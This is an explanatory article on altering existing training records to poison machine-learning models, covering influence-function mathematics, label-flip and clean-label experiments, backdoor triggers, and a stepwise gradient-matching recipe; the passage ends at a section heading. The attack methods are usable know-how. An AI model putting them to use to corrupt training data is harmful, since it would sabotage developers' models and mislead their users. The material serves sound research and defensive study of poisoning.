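# Altering existing training data: how small edits to critical records corrupt a model's outputs

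## What it means to alter existing training data

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than hand-written rules. Its developers train it on a set of examples, then use it on inputs that were not in the set. Anyone who can tamper with the examples therefore has some influence over the model's behaviour. Security researchers call such tampering data poisoning, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. An attacker can add harmful examples to the training set or change examples already in it. Changing existing examples leaves the set the same size, and it requires a different kind of access and leaves different traces than adding new ones.

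### How a model learns from records

For example, a dataset might contain 1,000 photographs of road signs, half of them stop signs and half speed-limit signs. Each photograph has a label, which is the answer "stop" or "speed limit". A photograph and its label together make one record. The developer wants a model that can name the sign in a new photograph.

The model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed calculation that uses them to turn a photograph into probabilities. The weights start out random, so the first answers are random too. Training improves them using the loss, a score for how wrong an answer is. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label. If the model gives "stop" a probability of 0.9 and the label is "stop", the loss is −ln 0.9, about 0.11. The training procedure adjusts every weight slightly in the direction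 that lowers the loss, a few records at a time, and goes through the dataset repeatedly until the average loss stops falling.

Changing that one label to "speed limit" leaves the photograph and the model the same, but it raises the loss to −ln 0.1, about 2.30, and the next update moves the weights in the opposite direction. One record in 1,000 usually has little effect on the weights compared with the rest, but the size of the effect varies from record to record. Influence functions are formulas that estimate the effect of changing one record without retraining the model.

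Language models learn in much the same way. A record may be a document, in which case the model predicts each next word and the loss depends on the word that actually comes next. A record may also be an instruction with a response, in which case the response serves as the label.

The photographs affect the model only during training. The finished model does not use them again, and it would answer exactly as before if the developer deleted them. An edit made after training therefore has no effect until somebody trains on the data again. That could mean training from scratch, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen dataset), or continual pretraining (further training of a language model on newly collected text). *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this dependence on retraining to distinguish poisoning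 from adversarial examples, where the attacker alters the photograph that the finished model is about to classify.

### Modification and its neighbours

A modification attack deliberately changes records already in a training set to make a model trained on that set behave wrongly. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, distinguish it from insertion and deletion by whether the number of records changes. If an attacker relabels ten stop signs in a dataset of 1,000 records, the dataset still has 1,000 records. An injection attack, which adds harmful records without changing existing ones, might add ten mislabelled stop signs and bring the total to 1,010. Deleting the only ten photographs taken at night would reduce it to 990, and the model may then fail after dark even though the remaining records are all correct.

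Some attacks corrupt a model without changing any training records. Someone with access to the finished model could overwrite its weights directly, which NIST classes as model poisoning. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) uses the same term when the attacker interferes with the training procedure and gives the victim an already corrupt model.

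Someone can also change a document that the model only looks up. In many chatbots, software retrieves passages relevant to a question and places them in the prompt, and the model answers from them. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested what happens when someone rewrites those passages, for instance so that the Eiffel Tower stands in Madrid. The system was a small Llama model that received three passages per question. Of the questions it answered correctly from clean passages, it got 0.4% wrong when no passage had changed, 35.7% when one had, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with all three. In many of these failures, the model did not commit to an answer. With three corrupted passages, the planted falsehood appeared in 15.2% of answers. The damage was immediate, and restoring the passages would undo it, because the model's weights never changed. An error learned in training stays in the weights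 after someone corrects the record, until further training removes it. *TRIS* (2026) points out that attacks at the retrieval stage require only access to the document collection, while classical poisoning goes through the training pipeline.

### What an edit changes

A label edit changes only the answer recorded for a photograph, while a content edit changes the photograph itself. An attacker with enough access can make both edits to the same record.

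A clean-label edit changes a record's content but leaves the label looking correct to a human. For example, an attacker might shift some pixel values in a photograph labelled "stop" by amounts too small to notice, so the stop sign is still plainly a stop sign. Many other content edits make the label look wrong. If the attacker instead pastes a speed-limit sign over the stop sign, the label becomes false, and the record misleads the model just as a wrong label would.

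Even a correctly labelled picture can corrupt a model's outputs. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes one method, called feature collision. Before a model classifies a photograph, it converts the photograph into internal measurements called features. The attacker picks a speed-limit sign that the model should get wrong, then adjusts the pixels of a few stop-sign photographs until their features are close to those of the chosen sign. A penalty for large pixel changes keeps the photographs close to the originals. A model trained on the adjusted photographs learns to associate features in this range, including those of the chosen speed-limit sign, with "stop".

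Clean-label edits matter in practice because they survive an inspection that would immediately expose a flipped label, as *SAGE* (2026) notes, and because attackers can use them without controlling the labels. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where an attacker can submit a file but antivirus software or another outside process labels it.

Any claim about such attacks depends on the edit budget, the limit on how many records the attacker may change and by how much. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) analyses a bounded attack, in which the attacker may alter up to a set number of records, within fixed limits on changes to their features, labels or both. Each altered record keeps its original place in the training order. Xu and colleagues typically let the attacker alter 1% of the training set, and only imperceptibly. For the road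 signs, that would be ten photographs that each look untouched.

### What an edit achieves

The crudest result is a general loss of accuracy. If an attacker flips 200 labels at random, the model may get worse at both kinds of sign. NIST notes that an attacker may need to flip the labels on a large share of the data to cause this, and that the damage usually shows up in the ordinary accuracy figures developers monitor.

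A targeted effect is a wrong output on chosen inputs while the model otherwise works normally. For example, the model might label the stop sign at one junction as "speed limit". If the developer tests the model on 200 photographs kept out of training and one of them shows that sign, the error lowers measured accuracy by half a percentage point; otherwise, the test result may not change.

A backdoor is a learned response that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Here the attacker might add a small yellow square to 20 of the stop signs and relabel them "speed limit". The trained model reads ordinary stop signs correctly but misreads those with a yellow square. Fendley and colleagues trace the first demonstration in deep neural networks to a 2017 experiment that put digital stickers on stop signs. The attacker has to alter both the training data and the sign that the camera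 will see, and NIST knows of no other kind of attack that requires control of both. The yellow-square attack edits both the content and the label of each record. Clean-label backdoors edit only the content, but they typically need more poisoned records.

### What is distinctive about modification

The number of records stays the same, so a check that only counts them will not detect the change. Editing a record's content also leaves the class balance at 500 and 500, but changing a single label shifts it to 499 and 501.

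Modifying a record also removes a good example while adding a bad one. Suppose only three of the photographs show a stop sign half hidden by branches. Relabelling one leaves the model with two correct examples of that situation and one wrong one, whereas adding a mislabelled fourth leaves it with three correct and one wrong. Jia and colleagues therefore treat a modification as a deletion plus an insertion, which makes it the hardest case in their analysis. They studied a defence in which many small models, each trained on a few randomly chosen records, vote on the answer, and they derived how many records an attacker can delete, insert or modify before the result could change. For the 1,000 road signs, with 30 records per small model and a vote split 90 to 10, their formulas guarantee the answer against 52 deletions, 19 insertions or 16 modifications.

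Those are worst-case guarantees, and in an actual attack the gap between adding and replacing records can be tiny. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), Lu, Kamath and Yu compared the two on a standard set of handwritten digits, using harmful records amounting to 3% of the clean data. Adding these records cut the accuracy of a simple linear model by 22.97 percentage points, and replacing existing records with them cut it by 23.10. For a convolutional neural network, which is a type common in image recognition, the drops were 9.55 and 9.62 points. But they chose which records to replace at random, and suggested that an attacker would ideally remove the most important ones. A critical record is one whose alteration changes a chosen output much more than altering a typical record would. If an attacker can find such records, modification could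 be much more powerful than this comparison suggests.

An attacker can often inject a record by posting a picture or filling in a form. Modifying an existing record requires access that is harder to get, because the attacker must be able to write to the stored dataset or to a source from which the developer will fetch the record again. Xu and colleagues concede that a real attacker would have no control over the clean data, and Lu, Kamath and Yu consider replacement less likely without direct access to the victim's infrastructure. The strength of this objection depends on who can write to the sources that developers use. Modification also gives the defender an advantage that injection does not, because the defender can compare the altered record with the original if a backup or archived copy survives.

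### Two borderline cases

A false sentence added to an existing encyclopedia article can be a new record or a change to an old one, depending on what the developer treats as a record. Language-model datasets often hold whole documents. If the new version of the article replaces the old one, the number of records is unchanged and the added sentence is a content edit. Fendley and colleagues likewise count inserting, deleting and substituting words as ways of altering an existing item. If the developer cuts articles into short passages, the sentence may end up in a passage of its own, which is then an injected record. The new version of the article is also an injected record if the developer keeps the old version alongside it. If a chatbot only looks the article up, the edit takes effect without training and belongs with Fasolino's rewritten passages.

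The other case is a photograph that its owner alters before anyone collects it. Goldblum and colleagues describe tools such as Fawkes and LowKey, which subtly change people's pictures before they post them, so that facial recognition systems built from scraped images fail to match their faces. The altered photograph is a new record, because the developer's dataset never contained the original. Technically, the change still looks just like a clean-label edit, because the pixels shift slightly and the name on the picture remains true. It would be a modification if the altered file replaced an original the developer had already collected.

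### One word for two attacks

Much of the literature uses "poisoning" for both adding samples and altering existing ones. NIST's definition covers "inserting or modifying training samples", and Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) include both in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*. Other papers use the terms more loosely. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, define poisoning as the injection of malicious samples, then list modifying existing samples as one way to do it. Their "data modification" category also includes samples that the attacker fabricated. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) uses "label manipulation" for points that the attacker adds to the training set, though the term suggests an edit to existing ones.

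A statement that 1% of a dataset was poisoned can therefore describe either attack, so readers need to check which one the researchers tested. If the training set grew, the attack was probably injection. If its size stayed the same, the harmful records could be altered versions of the ones they replaced or unrelated material. Xu and colleagues report a rough pattern. Studies of general accuracy loss usually add records and leave the clean set intact, while studies of targeted effects usually add noise to existing training images. The targeted studies thus measure the effect of replacing a record with an altered version, even where the assumed attacker could only upload pictures and wait for someone to collect them.

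## The mathematics of changing one record

To choose an edit that will change a model's outputs as intended, an attacker has to predict, before training, what the model would learn from the edited data. A line of arithmetic gives the answer for very simple models, but for neural networks the attacker can only estimate it, and the estimates can be badly wrong.

### The attacker's problem

Take the 1,000 road signs again. Call the original dataset D₀ and an edited version D. Training on D produces the weights θ̂(D), which ideally are the weights with the lowest average loss on D. The attacker has one output in mind, such as the probability that the model answers "speed limit" for the stop sign at a certain junction. Write f(θ) for that number. If the edit budget allows changes to B records, each by at most r, the attacker's problem is:

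choose D to make f(θ̂(D)) as large as possible,

where θ̂(D) is the θ that minimises the average loss on D,

and D differs from D₀ in at most B records, each by at most r.

Choosing how to alter the training data is a bilevel optimisation problem, with one optimisation nested inside another. The outer problem is to search over possible datasets. Scoring each dataset requires solving the inner problem, which is training a model on it.

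Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, put attacks on training data into this form. They borrowed it from machine teaching, which studies how a teacher who knows how a student learns should design the lesson. The attacker takes the teacher's role and minimises the sum of a "risk" (how far the trained model is from the one the attacker wants) and an "effort" (how much the data have changed). They assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm completely, which they admit is a strong assumption. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) has a variant in which the attacker looks for the smallest change to the training set that makes the trained model meet a chosen condition, such as giving a particular picture a particular wrong label.

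Trying every edit, retraining each time and keeping the best quickly becomes impractical as the number of edits grows. With a budget of one flipped label, it takes 1,000 training runs. With ten flipped labels there are about 2.6 × 10²³ combinations, and at one second per run the search would last about eight quadrillion years. Content edits create even more possibilities, because every pixel can change by many different amounts. In *HINT*, Van, Carey and Wu (2023) face the same nested problem from the defender's side, looking for small changes to training images that make a model harder to poison. They also dismiss trial by retraining as intractable.

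Bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, so no known method solves all of them efficiently, but smarter searches exist for special cases. Mei and Zhu consider the case where the loss is convex, roughly a bowl with a single lowest point, and the attacker can change the data by small amounts. They replace the inner problem with the condition that the slope is zero at the lowest point, then calculate how that point moves as the data change. They shift the data slightly in the direction that most helps the attacker, retrain the model, and repeat.

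Labels are discrete, so an attacker can't change one by a small amount. In *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners*, Mei and Zhu (2015) have the attacker choose a target model and score each flip by how much better the flipped label would fit that target. Each flip then has a fixed gain and uses a fixed amount of the attacker's budget, so choosing the best set of flips within the budget is a knapsack problem. That problem is NP-hard too, but repeatedly taking the flip with the most gain per unit of budget gives a usable approximate answer. Scoring flips against a fixed target leaves training out of the calculation, and Mei and Zhu concede that the victim's model may not end up at the target.

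### A worked example

With a single weight, one can do the whole calculation by hand. Fit the line y = θx to ten records, nine of them at (1, 1) and one at (10, 10). Here x is the content of a record and y is its label. Let the loss on a record be ½(y − θx)². The value of θ with the lowest average loss is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x²:

θ = (9 + 100) / (9 + 100) = 1.

If an attacker lowers the far record's label by 5, moving the record to (10, 5), then θ = (9 + 50)/109 ≈ 0.541. If the attacker instead lowers a near record's label by 5, moving that record to (1, −4), then θ = (8 − 4 + 100)/109 ≈ 0.954. The edit to the far record changes θ ten times as much. Changing a label by δ adds xδ to the numerator and doesn't change the denominator, so the effect of a given label change grows with the record's distance from zero. To bring θ down to 0.541 without touching the far record, the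 attacker would have to lower all nine near labels by about 5.6 each.

The best attack also depends on what limits the attacker. If the aim is to minimise the total amount of change, the best way to reach 0.541 is to alter only the far record. If the aim is to minimise the sum of the squared changes, which penalises large edits heavily, the best way is to lower the far label by 4.59 and every near label by 0.46. Mei and Zhu found the same difference with real data, the number of days that Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. The fitted line sloped down by 0.1 days a year, a sign of warming, and their fictitious attacker wanted it flat. The optimal attack altered only the last record, by a lot, when they measured total change, but altered all 101 records slightly when they measured squared change. The best attack is therefore very different when the limit is on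 the number of altered records than when it is on how conspicuous each alteration may be.

### Estimating an edit without retraining

Neural networks have no formula like the fraction above. The usual substitute is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and 1980s. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it into modern machine learning.

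Suppose there are n records. L(z, θ) is the loss on record z when the weights are θ, R(θ) is the average loss over all n records, and θ̂ is the set of weights that minimises R. The gradient ∇θ lists the slope of a quantity with respect to each weight. The Hessian H is the table of second derivatives of R at θ̂, which describes how sharply the average loss curves upward as the weights move away from θ̂ in each direction.

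Start by giving one record z a little extra weight, ε. The new best weights minimise R(θ) + εL(z, θ). Call the shift from the old weights to the new ones Δ. At the new minimum the slope is zero:

∇θR(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇θL(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.

At θ̂ itself the slope of R was zero, and close to θ̂ it grows in proportion to the curvature, so the first term is about HΔ. The second term is about ε∇θL(z, θ̂), because correcting it for the shift would only add a product of two small numbers. Therefore HΔ + ε∇θL(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, which gives

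Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇θL(z, θ̂).

This is the influence function for reweighting a record. Each record starts with weight 1/n in the average, so setting ε = −1/n estimates the effect of deleting z.

Altering a record means deleting the old version and inserting the new one, the same decomposition that Jia and colleagues use in their guarantees. Write z + δ for the altered record, where δ lists the change to every pixel or to the label. Taking weight 1/n away from z and giving it to z + δ yields

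Δθ ≈ −(1/n) H⁻¹ [∇θL(z + δ, θ̂) − ∇θL(z, θ̂)].

This version needs only the record before and after the edit, so one can apply it to a flipped label or a replaced word. If δ is small, the difference in brackets is about [∇z∇θL(z, θ̂)] δ. The table ∇z∇θL contains mixed second derivatives, which give the change in the slope for each weight as each entry of the record changes. The result is

**Δθ ≈ −(1/n) H⁻¹ [∇z∇θL(z, θ̂)] δ.**

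(Anyone checking this against Koh and Liang will find a stray minus sign in one intermediate line. Their final formula is right. Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Infusion*, who build an attack on it, derive it without the slip.)

In the worked example n is 10, and the slope of the loss on a record is −x(y − θx). Differentiating that by θ gives x², which averages 10.9 over the ten records, so H = 10.9. Differentiating it by the label y gives −x. The formula becomes

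Δθ ≈ −(1/10) × (1/10.9) × (−x) × δ = xδ/109.

For δ = −5, it gives −0.459 at the far record and −0.046 at a near one, exactly the changes that refitting the line produced.

All ten records already lie on the line, so the loss on each has zero slope and the reweighting formula gives zero. Deleting any of them, even the far one, leaves θ at 1. A record can therefore be the best one to edit even when deleting it would change nothing.

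### A ranking and a direction

The attacker wants to change an output, and the weights are only a means to that. For a small shift in the weights, the output changes by about Δf ≈ ∇θf(θ̂)ᵀΔθ, the slope of the output with respect to each weight times the shift in that weight, summed over all weights. Putting in the formula for Δθ gives Δf ≈ gᵀδ, where

g = −(1/n) [∇z∇θL(z, θ̂)]ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇θf(θ̂).

For a photograph, g has one entry per pixel, equal to the rise in the attacker's chosen output per unit of increase in that pixel. To raise the output, the attacker brightens pixels with positive entries and darkens those with negative ones. If the budget caps the overall length of δ at r, the best edit has the same direction as g and raises the output by about r times the length of g. If the budget instead lets every pixel move by up to r, the best edit moves each one by the full r, up or down according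 to the sign of its entry. Koh and Liang apply this sign-based edit in small steps, retraining the model after each one.

The attacker can also compute g for every record and sort the records by its length, which puts the critical records for this output at the top. The part that takes the most computation, H⁻¹∇θf(θ̂), is the same for every record, so the attacker computes it once. After that, each record requires little more than a gradient calculation, whereas trial and error would need a training run per record. The attacker can estimate the combined effect of several edits by adding up the separate estimates, but this ignores any interaction between the edits.

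Researchers, including Rosser and colleagues and Van and colleagues, often use the reweighting formula to choose which records to change and the altering formula only to design the change. In the ten-record example, this method could not distinguish between records, because every reweighting score is zero. Real records rarely fit a model perfectly, so their scores are not all tied, but the scores still rank records by the effect of deleting them, not editing them. Experiments are needed to show whether that ranking is good enough for choosing which records to edit.

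### Why the estimate is only approximate in deep networks

The estimate was exact for the label edits because the squared loss is quadratic in θ, its slope changes in proportion to the label, and H does not depend on the labels. It is no longer exact when the edit changes a record's content. If the far record moves from x = 10 to x = 10.1 and keeps its label, the formula predicts a change in θ of −0.0092, and refitting gives −0.0091. If the record moves to x = 15 instead, the formula predicts θ = 0.541, but refitting gives 159/234 ≈ 0.679. The formula still uses the old curvature of 10.9, but the edit has raised it to 23.4.

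*Generalized Influence Functions for Better Model Change Estimates* (Lyu, Jang and colleagues, 2023) derives a limit on the error in predicting how deleting records changes a model with a convex loss. The limit grows with the square of the predicted shift in the weights, so large edits can again produce large errors. Predictions can also be wrong in directions where the loss is nearly flat, because dividing by a curvature close to zero turns a tiny slope into a very large predicted change.

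Deep networks have many such directions, and their loss is not bowl-shaped. Many sets of weights fit the data equally well, some directions curve downward, and developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. H may then have no inverse, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) states that the classical formula is undefined in that case.

The standard repair is to replace H with G + λI. G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, which is computed as if the model's outputs were linear in the weights near θ̂, and which never curves downward. The damping term λI adds a little upward curvature in every direction so the matrix has an inverse, but it also shifts the answer. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) measured a curvature of about −5 in one direction of an image model's Hessian, while the damping they considered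 reasonable was around 0.0001, so damping the raw Hessian by that amount would leave it curving downward in that direction.

The size of H or G is a separate obstacle. For a model with a million weights, either matrix has a trillion entries, and inverting it directly would take on the order of 10¹⁸ operations. Koh and Liang use a method called LiSSA, which approximates the product H⁻¹∇θf(θ̂) through repeated small corrections without writing out the matrix. A newer method, EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), treats each layer of the network separately and approximates its part of G by combining two much smaller matrices. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of G has a trillion entries, but the two smaller matrices have only a million each.

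Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, found EK-FAC about as accurate as LiSSA and much faster. They used it on language models with up to 52 billion weights, but covered only one type of layer. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, object that the two-table form builds in an error that no amount of data removes. Their alternative samples many sets of weights close to the trained ones and measures how the loss on a record and the chosen output vary together, so it doesn't need H. In models where the classical formula is valid, their method agrees with it to leading order.

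Even with better curvature, the estimate can differ from the result of real retraining because the two measure different things. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compared estimated effects of removing single records with actual retraining. The two agreed well for logistic regression, a simple convex model, and poorly for neural networks. Most of the gap came from three differences between the procedures. Retraining starts from fresh random weights, while the estimate starts from the trained ones. Damping holds the estimate close to those trained weights. If the original training stopped early, further training changes the model even when the data stay the same. The straight-line approximation and the inexact inversion together contributed at least ten times less to the gap in most networks.

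The damped estimate predicts fairly well how a trained model would adjust to a changed record while keeping its weights and its other predictions close to what they were. This is more like a short further round of training on edited data than training from scratch. Koh and Liang's early success, a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual effects in a small convolutional network of 2,616 weights, may be partly due to their having retrained the network from its existing weights.

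Even under that reading, influence functions can forecast only a limited number of further training steps, according to Schioppa and colleagues. They proved a bound on how far apart two training runs can drift when their losses differ only slightly, and confirmed in experiments that the drift grows until the straight-line prediction fails. Rosser and colleagues saw this in practice, as the effect of their edits generally shrank as retraining went on.

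An attacker does not need accurate influence scores if the scores rank the records correctly, and Van and colleagues defend their use of the scores on that ground. But Schioppa and colleagues cite experiments in which even the ranking agreed poorly with the results of retraining. For a deep network, the formula is best used to find candidate records, and only retraining can confirm that they are critical.

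### What makes a record critical

In the formula, a record's effect grows with how strongly it pulls on the weights and how little the rest of the data resists that pull, which H⁻¹ expresses.

How much a record influences a model depends on the type of model. Koh and Liang show that in logistic regression, reweighting a record has more effect when the model fits that record badly, so outliers can dominate the result. A support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, separates two classes with a boundary. Mei and Zhu note that a small edit to a record affects the model only if the record lies near the boundary or on the wrong side of it.

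Small edits can change a model's predictions more easily for groups with few records. Koh and Liang showed this with a model that predicted which diabetic patients would return to hospital, using the records of 20,000 patients. Of the 24 young children in the data, they removed 20 who had not returned, leaving four, three of whom had returned. The model then made wrong predictions for many children it had not seen. For one of those errors, each of the four remaining children had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient. Inspecting the model's weights would not have singled out the children in this way, because 14 of its 127 features had larger weights than the one marking a patient as a child.

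In the ten-record example, the far record is critical because it is the only one at (10, 10). With nine more records there, lowering one far label by 5 moves θ by only 0.05, compared with 0.46 for the same edit before.

The best record to edit depends just as much on which prediction the attacker wants to change. Suppose the model has an intercept, so that y = a + θx, and is fitted to the original ten records. The best line now passes through the average of the near labels at x = 1 and through the far label at x = 10. Lowering the far label by 5 lowers the prediction at x = 10 by 5 and leaves the prediction at x = 1 unchanged. Lowering one near label by 5 lowers the prediction at x = 1 by 0.56 and leaves the prediction at x = 10 unchanged.

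In richer models, a record's similarity to the target is a poor guide to its influence. When Koh and Liang trained a model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, some of the training 7s made it less confident that a test image was a 7. The most influential records also vary with the model. Grosse and colleagues looked for the training passages that most influenced a language model's response about being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, these were unrelated passages that shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the response. For a model with 52 billion weights, they were passages on related themes. A few passages had far more influence than most in these models, but the influence on a typical response was still spread over many passages, so it may be impossible to overturn one by altering a handful of records. However, Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction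 of the training text and may have missed more influential passages.

Which records are critical depends on the output, the model and the other records, and any edit to the data can change which ones they are. A dataset therefore has no fixed list of critical records that an attacker could steal or a defender could keep secret.

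## Experiments that change labels or slightly alter images

The surest way to learn what an edit does is to train a model on the edited data and count its mistakes. Most such experiments use small public image collections, because every trial needs at least one training run. Some models lose almost no accuracy when a fifth of their labels are wrong, while changing pixels in one image in 2,000 can be enough to produce a specific mistake chosen in advance. Much of this difference comes from whether the edits all push the model in the same direction.

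### Random label flips

Early attacks targeted support vector machines. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov studied flipped training labels in these models in 2011, and in 2012 they crafted training points that raised a model's test error. Xu and colleagues class the 2012 attack as one that adds records without changing the clean data, so only the 2011 work concerns altering existing records.

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, tested random label flips on two collections of small grey images in ten classes: MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). From each they took 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images. They picked 5%, 10% or 20% of the training records at random and gave each a random wrong label, leaving the images and the number of records unchanged. They then retrained logistic regression and a linear support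 vector machine (SVM), which both separate classes with straight boundaries, and a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees.

| Data and model | Accuracy with no flips | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | 90.05% | 87.65% | 85.90% | 83.00% |
| Digits, linear SVM | 84.00% | 81.25% | 80.45% | 79.05% |
| Digits, random forest | 94.75% | 94.20% | 94.40% | 94.00% |
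| Clothing, logistic regression | 82.95% | 81.05% | 79.75% | 77.95% |
| Clothing, linear SVM | 76.65% | 71.50% | 70.05% | 70.65% |
| Clothing, random forest | 84.55% | 83.85% | 83.95% | 84.35% |

With 1,600 of the 8,000 labels wrong, logistic regression lost about seven percentage points of accuracy on the digits, and the random forest lost less than one. On the clothing images, the forest lost 0.20 points, or four test images. Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed, so differences this small may be due to chance. They did not test neural networks or deliberately chosen label flips.

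### Why scattered errors often do little harm

Suppose a fifth of the labels in a ten-class dataset are wrong at random. Of the images that show a 3, 80% still have the label "3", and about 2.2% have each of the nine wrong labels. A model that minimises its average loss over many similar images gives each answer a probability close to that answer's share of the labels. Its top answer is therefore still "3", but with less confidence.

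Scattered flips change that top answer only when a wrong label becomes more common than the correct one, which requires errors in more than 90% of the records. If every flip turns a 3 into an 8, relabelling just over half of the 3s is enough, or about 5% of the whole dataset. An attacker who targets only one kind of image needs even fewer flips. Three of the 1,000 road signs are half-hidden stop signs, and relabelling two of them, 0.2% of the dataset, gives the wrong label a majority in that group.

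This arithmetic assumes that the model averages over similar images, which neural networks do only in part. A large network can also memorise individual wrong labels if it trains for long enough. Even then, the errors tend to be limited to images similar to the mislabelled ones, and most new images have correctly labelled neighbours. A linear model cannot limit errors in this way, because every record affects the same few boundaries. That probably explains why the two linear models in the table lost more accuracy than the forest.

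### Errors concentrated on one class

*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2026) used a dataset of about 9,600 sound recordings of vehicles at intersections in Melbourne, of which 84.4% are cars and 2.7% are trucks. Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars, which is 0.5% of the dataset but about 26% of the trucks available for training. A small neural network trained on these labels mistook 95.7% of the test trucks for cars. Its overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as before the attack.

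The 26% is well short of a majority, but cars outnumber trucks about 31 to 1. Where a truck sounds like some of the cars, "car" may already be close to the most common label, and flipping a few labels could make it the most common.

The experiment is weak evidence, though. A program that always answered "car" would score about 84%, so the clean network had learned little about the other vehicles. If it did recognise trucks, misclassifying nearly all of them should have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 points, but accuracy did not fall. Dahme trained only three networks per setting, and lists one setting with 192 flipped trucks although the training set held about 182. One of Dahme's conclusions holds regardless of the experiment. If a class makes up 2.7% of the test data, getting all of it wrong cannot by itself lower overall accuracy by more than 2.7 points, so a developer who looks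 only at the overall figure could easily miss the failure.

### Chosen flips against random ones

Choosing which labels to flip does more harm than flipping the same number at random. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) compares the two methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attacker controls one of several computers that train a model together. The attacker sees the model's gradient in every round and can change some labels on the records that computer handles, but cannot add records or alter images.

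For each record, the attacker calculates how far a wrong label would turn the average gradient away from its direction on the unaltered data. The average is a sum over records, so the attacker can score each label change separately and make the changes with the highest scores. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that this is the best choice for a single round of training with multi-class logistic regression, but it may not be the best over a whole training run.

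Over six runs per setting, the chosen flips generally lowered accuracy more than the same number of random flips, both for logistic regression and for a small neural network. For a fixed number of flips, the attack was also often more damaging when the attacker had more records to choose from. So an attacker who can pick 50 labels out of 500 would usually do more harm than one who can reach only 50 records and flips them all. Some labels therefore matter much more than others, as the idea of a critical record implies.

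El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi let the attacker in this experiment choose new flips in every round, based on the model's current state. Someone who edits a stored dataset once, before training, has to settle on one set of flips and would probably do less damage.

### Gradient matching

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) introduced a clean-label attack, for attackers who cannot change labels, that makes barely noticeable changes to pixels. One of its examples is a security system that classifies images of luggage. The attacker wants the system to label one bag as safe and can slightly alter a small part of the training set.

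The simplest attack would be to add a picture of the bag to the training set with the label "safe". Deep networks can fit almost any label, so the model would learn the mistake. Geiping and colleagues assume the attacker cannot add this picture or change a label. Instead, they alter other pictures to produce the same training signal as the mislabeled picture would. In one test, they tried to make the model label a photograph of an otter "Labrador retriever".

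1. Take a model already trained on clean data, with weights θ. Compute the gradient of its loss on the otter photograph with the label "Labrador". Call this g_target. Moving the weights a little in the opposite direction would make the model more likely to call the otter a Labrador.
2. Pick a small number of training photographs of real Labradors, at random. Their labels are correct and stay as they are.
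3. Compute the gradient of the loss on these photographs, added together. Call this g_edited.
4. Adjust the pixels so that g_edited points in a direction closer to g_target. The quantity to minimise is

   1 − (g_target · g_edited) / (‖g_target‖ ‖g_edited‖),

   which is 0 when the two directions are identical and 1 when they are at right angles.
5. After every adjustment, cut back any pixel change that exceeds the limit. A common limit is 16 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.
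6. Repeat for 250 steps, start again from eight different random changes, and keep the best result.

The victim then trains a new model on the altered dataset in the ordinary way. A training step of size α on the edited photographs moves the weights by −α g_edited, so the loss on the otter with the label "Labrador" changes by roughly

−α (g_target · g_edited).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and this loss falls. The victim thinks the model is learning about Labradors, but the same steps also teach it that one otter is a Labrador. Geiping and colleagues prove that the loss on the planted mistake keeps falling if the steps are small enough and the gradients stay aligned. The gradients may not stay aligned, because the attacker aligns them for one set of weights and the victim's model passes through many others. When Geiping and colleagues measured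 the alignment during training on altered data, its average stayed positive. On clean data it was usually negative, so normal training pushed the model away from the mistake.

This attack gives ordinary images an unusual effect on the model, so it needs no critical records. Other attacks instead use influence functions to choose which records to alter.

Geiping and colleagues altered 1% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, changing each pixel value by at most 16. They tested ten combinations of target and wrong label, each on eight newly trained ResNet-18s, a common type of network. On average, the networks gave the target the chosen wrong label 90% of the time. Under the same conditions, feature collision, which matches features instead of gradients, succeeded 1.25% of the time. Feature collision works better when the victim fine-tunes a model whose features hardly change.

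The attack also worked on ImageNet, which has over a million training images. Altering 0.05% of them by at most 8 brightness levels succeeded 80% of the time across ten targets, with one network trained for each. Making the altered images took less than four hours of computing on graphics processors. In all these tests, the altered images replaced the originals, so the datasets did not grow.

### What later tests of gradient matching found

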